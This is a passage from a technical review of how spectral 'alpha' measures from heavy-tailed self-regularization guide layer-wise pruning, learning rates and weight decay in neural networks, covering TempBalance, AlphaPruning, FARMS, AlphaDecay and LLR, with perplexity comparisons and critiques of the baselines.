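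The derivation covers only the final layer. For deeper layers, Wilson and colleagues justify the formula by treating each matrix as part of an artificial regression problem. The formula tracked test error closely for every layer of one ResNet50, but for most query-key matrices in Pythia-12B it showed a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

The comparison also assumes that the models share a training dataset and, in the version for language models, that their last layers have the same number of dimensions. Checkpoints from a single Pythia run meet both conditions. Pythia models of different sizes share their training text but not their dimensions, and the Qwen3.5 models also differ in size. This derivation does not explain the correlations for language models, though they may be real.

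## Do spectral measures help to prune and tune individual layers?

Comparing alpha between the layers of one model avoids most of the differences in size, architecture and training data that make comparisons between models unreliable. Several methods remove more weights from layers with a higher alpha, or train those layers harder, on the HT-SR assumption that they have learned less.

### From alpha to a setting for each layer

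Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, introduced the formula that later methods adapt. Their method, TempBalance, measures each layer's alpha after every pass through the training data and multiplies the learning rate of layer i by

mᵢ = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)

where α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest alphas in the network, and the researcher chooses the limits s₁ and s₂. For pruning, the multipliers apply to the share of weights to remove, and a further constant scales them so that the whole model loses the intended share.

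Take three layers of equal size with alphas of 2, 2.5 and 4. The middle layer is a quarter of the way from the lowest alpha to the highest, which gives these settings:

| Alpha | Learning rate (base 0.1, limits 0.5 and 1.5) | Weights removed (target 70%, limits 0.8 and 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 0.075 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 87% |

The formula uses only the relative positions of the alphas, so layers with alphas of 12, 12.5 and 14 would get the same settings as layers with 2.00, 2.01 and 2.04. Under HT-SR, all three layers in the first set would count as nearly random, and the differences in the second set could easily be estimation error. The formula's success therefore cannot support the claim that 2 is the ideal value.

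These alphas also differ from WeightWatcher's. Zhou and colleagues found that searching for the best starting point of the tail made training unstable, so they start the tail at the median. Their alpha therefore describes the upper half of the spectrum, including much of the bulk. TempBalance beat a tuned uniform learning rate in all their main tests, which used small image classifiers. It added about 6% to the training time of one classifier.

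### Pruning LLaMA-7B

*AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to language models. It averages alpha over the matrices in each transformer block and removes the same share of weights from each matrix in that block. A separate method, such as Wanda or SparseGPT, chooses which weights to remove. Wanda removes small weights that receive small inputs, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the layer's output.

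The main rival for deciding how much to remove from each block was OWL, which counts unusually large activations. The table shows the perplexity of Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is 5.68 before pruning:

| Weights removed | Wanda, uniform | Wanda, OWL | Wanda, AlphaPruning | SparseGPT, uniform | SparseGPT, OWL | SparseGPT, AlphaPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.26 | 7.22 | 7.18 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 7.30 |
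| 60% | 10.63 | 9.35 | 9.47 | 10.56 | 9.51 | 9.73 |
| 70% | 84.5 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| 80% | 5889 | 1003 | 699 | 188 | 85 | 82 |

AlphaPruning is far better than uniform pruning at 70% and 80% sparsity, but OWL achieves most of the same gain. At 50%, where the pruned model still works well, the choice of method hardly matters. At 80%, even the best perplexity is 14 times that of the intact model. Brief fine-tuning removes most of the difference between uniform pruning and AlphaPruning. With SparseGPT at 80%, it brought the uniformly pruned model to a perplexity of 20.1 and the AlphaPruning model to 18.5.

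The advantage over uniform pruning extends to larger models. When SparseGPT removed 70% of the weights in LLaMA-2 70B, perplexity was 9.28 with uniform pruning, 7.65 with OWL and 7.57 with AlphaPruning.

*Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) still includes AlphaPruning among the established allocation methods, but other recent work allocates more finely. *GroupMask* (2026) learned a separate share for each matrix while removing half the weights overall, which lowered perplexity from 10.02 to 8.30. About half of the variation in these shares was between types of matrix, which a rule that sets one share per block cannot capture. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested AlphaPruning with a hardware-friendly pattern that keeps, on average, four of every eight weights. AlphaPruning's perplexity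 was 8.58, compared with 8.57 for uniform pruning. A method that also varies pruning within each matrix did better.

Other ways of treating layers differently have also had mixed results. *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) uses each layer's largest activations to decide how much of it to prune. With half the weights removed, this lowered perplexity from 12.92 under uniform pruning to 10.96 in LLaMA-2-7B, but gave no benefit in Mistral-7B. The uniform baseline also looks weak, since Lu and colleagues measured 7.26 for the older LLaMA-7B. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found uniform allocation competitive with OWL on reasoning tasks at 20% pruning.

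### Norms, activations and depth

Lu and colleagues also put other measures into the same formula. These are the perplexities of LLaMA-7B with 70% of its weights removed:

| Basis for allocation | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| Largest squared singular value | 246.8 | 29.0 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| Stable rank | 41.2 | 24.9 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.6 | 20.0 |
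| Activation outliers (OWL's own rule) | 24.6 | 19.5 |
| Alpha, one share per block | 23.9 | 18.5 |
| Alpha, one share per matrix | 58.7 | 25.1 |

Alpha easily outperforms the norms. However, the formula always removes more from layers where a measure is higher, so a norm would look useless if its higher values marked layers that should be pruned less.

In the last row, setting a separate pruning share for each matrix loses most of the gain, and with SparseGPT the result is only slightly better than uniform pruning. This is harder to reconcile with HT-SR, because separate shares should help if alpha showed how well each matrix had learned. At this level of pruning, any benefit from alpha comes mostly from the differences between blocks.

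Those differences largely follow depth. In LLaMA-7B, alpha tends to rise from early blocks to late ones, so AlphaPruning prunes the early blocks less. OWL derives a similar profile from activations. A fixed rule could also produce such a profile without measuring anything. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) describes one, ATP, which increases the pruning share by equal steps with depth. The baselines that Lu and colleagues list do not include such a rule, so it is unclear how much of AlphaPruning's gain depends on spectra.

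Depth alone is not always the best guide either. On the small model OPT-125M, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) got better results from a single cutoff for the whole model than from ATP's depth rule. In LLaMA-7B, however, removing half the weights with a single cutoff on Wanda's scores raised perplexity to 14,848. The right share of weights to remove from a layer therefore depends partly on how the pruning method scores them.

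Which layers tolerate more compression also depends on the method. When Lu and colleagues truncated the singular values of LLaMA-7B instead of deleting entries, the rule reversed, and it worked better to compress the layers with heavier tails more. Truncation keeps the largest singular values, which account for more of the total in a heavy-tailed layer, while deleting entries disturbs the whole spectrum. Alpha can therefore help predict how a particular method will damage a layer, even if it doesn't measure how well the layer has learned.

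### How a matrix's shape biases alpha

Elongated random matrices still have higher alphas than square ones when the tail starts at the median. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives an alpha of about 2.1 for a random 768 × 768 matrix and 3.0 for a random 768 × 2048 matrix, the shapes of the attention and MLP matrices in a small LLaMA-style model. TempBalance's formula would therefore treat the MLP matrices as less trained even if none of the matrices had learned anything.

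*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method called FARMS. It slides a window of fixed shape, usually square, across each matrix to cut out overlapping submatrices, then computes alpha from their pooled squared singular values. Hu and colleagues argue that this preserves what training has added, because a learned rank-one term normally extends over the whole matrix, so every window contains part of it.

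However, the trace is weaker than the original. Cutting a 4096 × 4096 matrix into 2000 × 2000 windows reduces the gain of an evenly spread term by 51%, but the threshold for standing out from noise by only 30%. A term must therefore be 1.4 times as strong to produce an outlier in a window as in the full matrix, and 2.9 times as strong with 500 × 500 windows. This may be why the smallest windows worked worst when Hu and colleagues used FARMS to prune LLaMA-7B.

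The clearest evidence that shape bias does harm comes from image classifiers. TempBalance normally leaves out layers with extreme shapes, such as the 512 × 100 last layer of a ResNet18. When it included every layer of VGG19, accuracy on small photographs in 100 classes fell from 74.2% to 73.2%, almost the same as with a uniform learning rate (73.1%). With FARMS, TempBalance included every layer and reached 74.3%.

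The gain in pruning is less certain. Hu and colleagues report that when AlphaPruning and SparseGPT were used to remove 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, adding FARMS lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. But Lu and colleagues had reported 82.0 in the same setting without FARMS. The 79.4 result was also the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows, which averaged 86.8. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, FARMS improved perplexity from 180.4 to 175.9 with 80% of the weights removed but made it slightly worse with 75% removed.

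One reason to expect little from FARMS here is that every block of LLaMA-7B contains matrices of the same shapes, so a bias that adds the same amount to each block's average alpha cancels out in the formula. Shape matters more when a method compares individual matrices, which may be part of why AlphaPruning did so badly with one share per matrix.

### Weight decay and learning rates for language models

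He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, use the formula to set weight decay. To even out alpha across the model, they give stronger decay to matrices with a higher alpha, which shrinks them more even though they have supposedly learned too little. This allocation lowered alpha in MLP matrices and raised it in attention matrices.

*One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLR, which multiplies the uniform learning rate by between 1 and 5 for each matrix. LLR updates the multipliers every 100 steps during the first fifth of training, after which the alphas change little, and it phases in each change gradually. The token embeddings and the output layer always get the maximum multiplier, because their alphas are so high that including them in the calculation would push the other matrices' multipliers towards 1.

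The table compares both methods with uniform settings. For AlphaDecay, it uses the best of three base decay strengths on each side.

| Method | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, uniform | Perplexity, set by alpha | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDecay | 60 million | 1 billion | 32.39 | 31.56 | 2.6 |
| AlphaDecay | 135 million | 2 billion | 22.99 | 22.55 | 1.9 |
| AlphaDecay | 350 million | 6 billion | 16.74 | 16.66 | 0.5 |
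| AlphaDecay | 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 | 0.8 |
| LLR | 60 million | 1.5 billion | 21.94 | 20.30 | 7.5 |
| LLR | 135 million | 3 billion | 17.86 | 17.03 | 4.6 |
| LLR | 350 million | 7 billion | 12.96 | 12.71 | 1.9 |
| LLR | 350 million | 20 billion | 11.29 | 11.05 | 2.1 |
| LLR | 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 1.8 |
| LLR | 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 0.3 |
| LLR | 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 1.8 |

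The uniform weight decay that AlphaDecay was compared with may not have been well tuned for the two smallest models. The best value was the largest of the three tried, so a larger one might have done better. AlphaDecay could exceed that value because its multipliers reached 3 or 5.

LLR was compared with a better-tuned baseline. In the 135-million-parameter model, uniform learning rates of 0.0007, 0.001 and 0.002 gave perplexities of 18.8, 17.9 and 18.1, compared with 17.03 for LLR. Using LLR's maximum rate of 0.005 in every layer gave 70.8. LLR also improved models trained with Muon instead of AdamW.

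The benefit is largest in the smallest models and almost disappears in the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. LLR may therefore speed up early training more than it improves the final result, although the 350-million-parameter model kept its gain when trained on nearly three times as much text. Even the 3-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

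Liang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) used LLR in *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* to train models of up to 1 billion parameters that run the same layers several times. Their best model averaged 50.85% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 49.58% for a simpler looped design. This comparison is between architectures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rates.

### Does alpha measure training quality, or do layers just differ?

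*One LR Doesn't Fit All* includes two controls. In the 135-million-parameter model, assigning the multipliers at random gave a perplexity of 17.97, slightly worse than the uniform rate, so unequal rates do not help by themselves. Reversing the rule, so that a higher alpha meant a lower rate, gave a much worse perplexity of 27.18.

But reversing the rule also reverses which types of matrix get higher learning rates. Under LLR, the embeddings and MLP matrices get higher rates because their alphas are consistently higher than those of the attention matrices. Some of this difference comes from shape, which LLR does not correct for. A value matrix in the uniformly trained model had an alpha of 2.01, barely below the 2.1 of a random square matrix. A fixed table of rates, with a high rate for embeddings, a medium one for MLPs and a low one for attention, might therefore work as well as measuring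 alpha.

The closest comparison in the paper is a rival method with fixed ratios for each type of layer, which scored 18.54, worse than the uniform rate. But that method used its own ratios and a base rate ten times lower than LLR's. A more direct test would record LLR's average multiplier for each type of matrix in one run and use those averages as constants in another. If the second run did as well, measuring alpha would add nothing beyond knowing the type of matrix.

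One experiment partly separates the two explanations. He, Tu and colleagues removed the MLPs from the 135-million-parameter model, which left only square attention matrices between the embeddings and the output layer. LLR still lowered perplexity, from 22.80 to 22.23. Differences in matrix shape or between attention and MLPs can't explain this gain, but the higher learning rate for the embeddings might.

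Hu and colleagues tested the link between alpha and learning more directly. They trained two-layer networks of different widths on a function that depends on a single direction in the input, and measured how well the first layer's weights aligned with that direction. The correlation between alignment and alpha was −0.51 with the usual alpha and −0.89 with FARMS. So alpha can track learning once the effect of shape is removed, at least in a single layer that has only one direction to learn. But the networks differed in width, which could have influenced both alignment and alpha.
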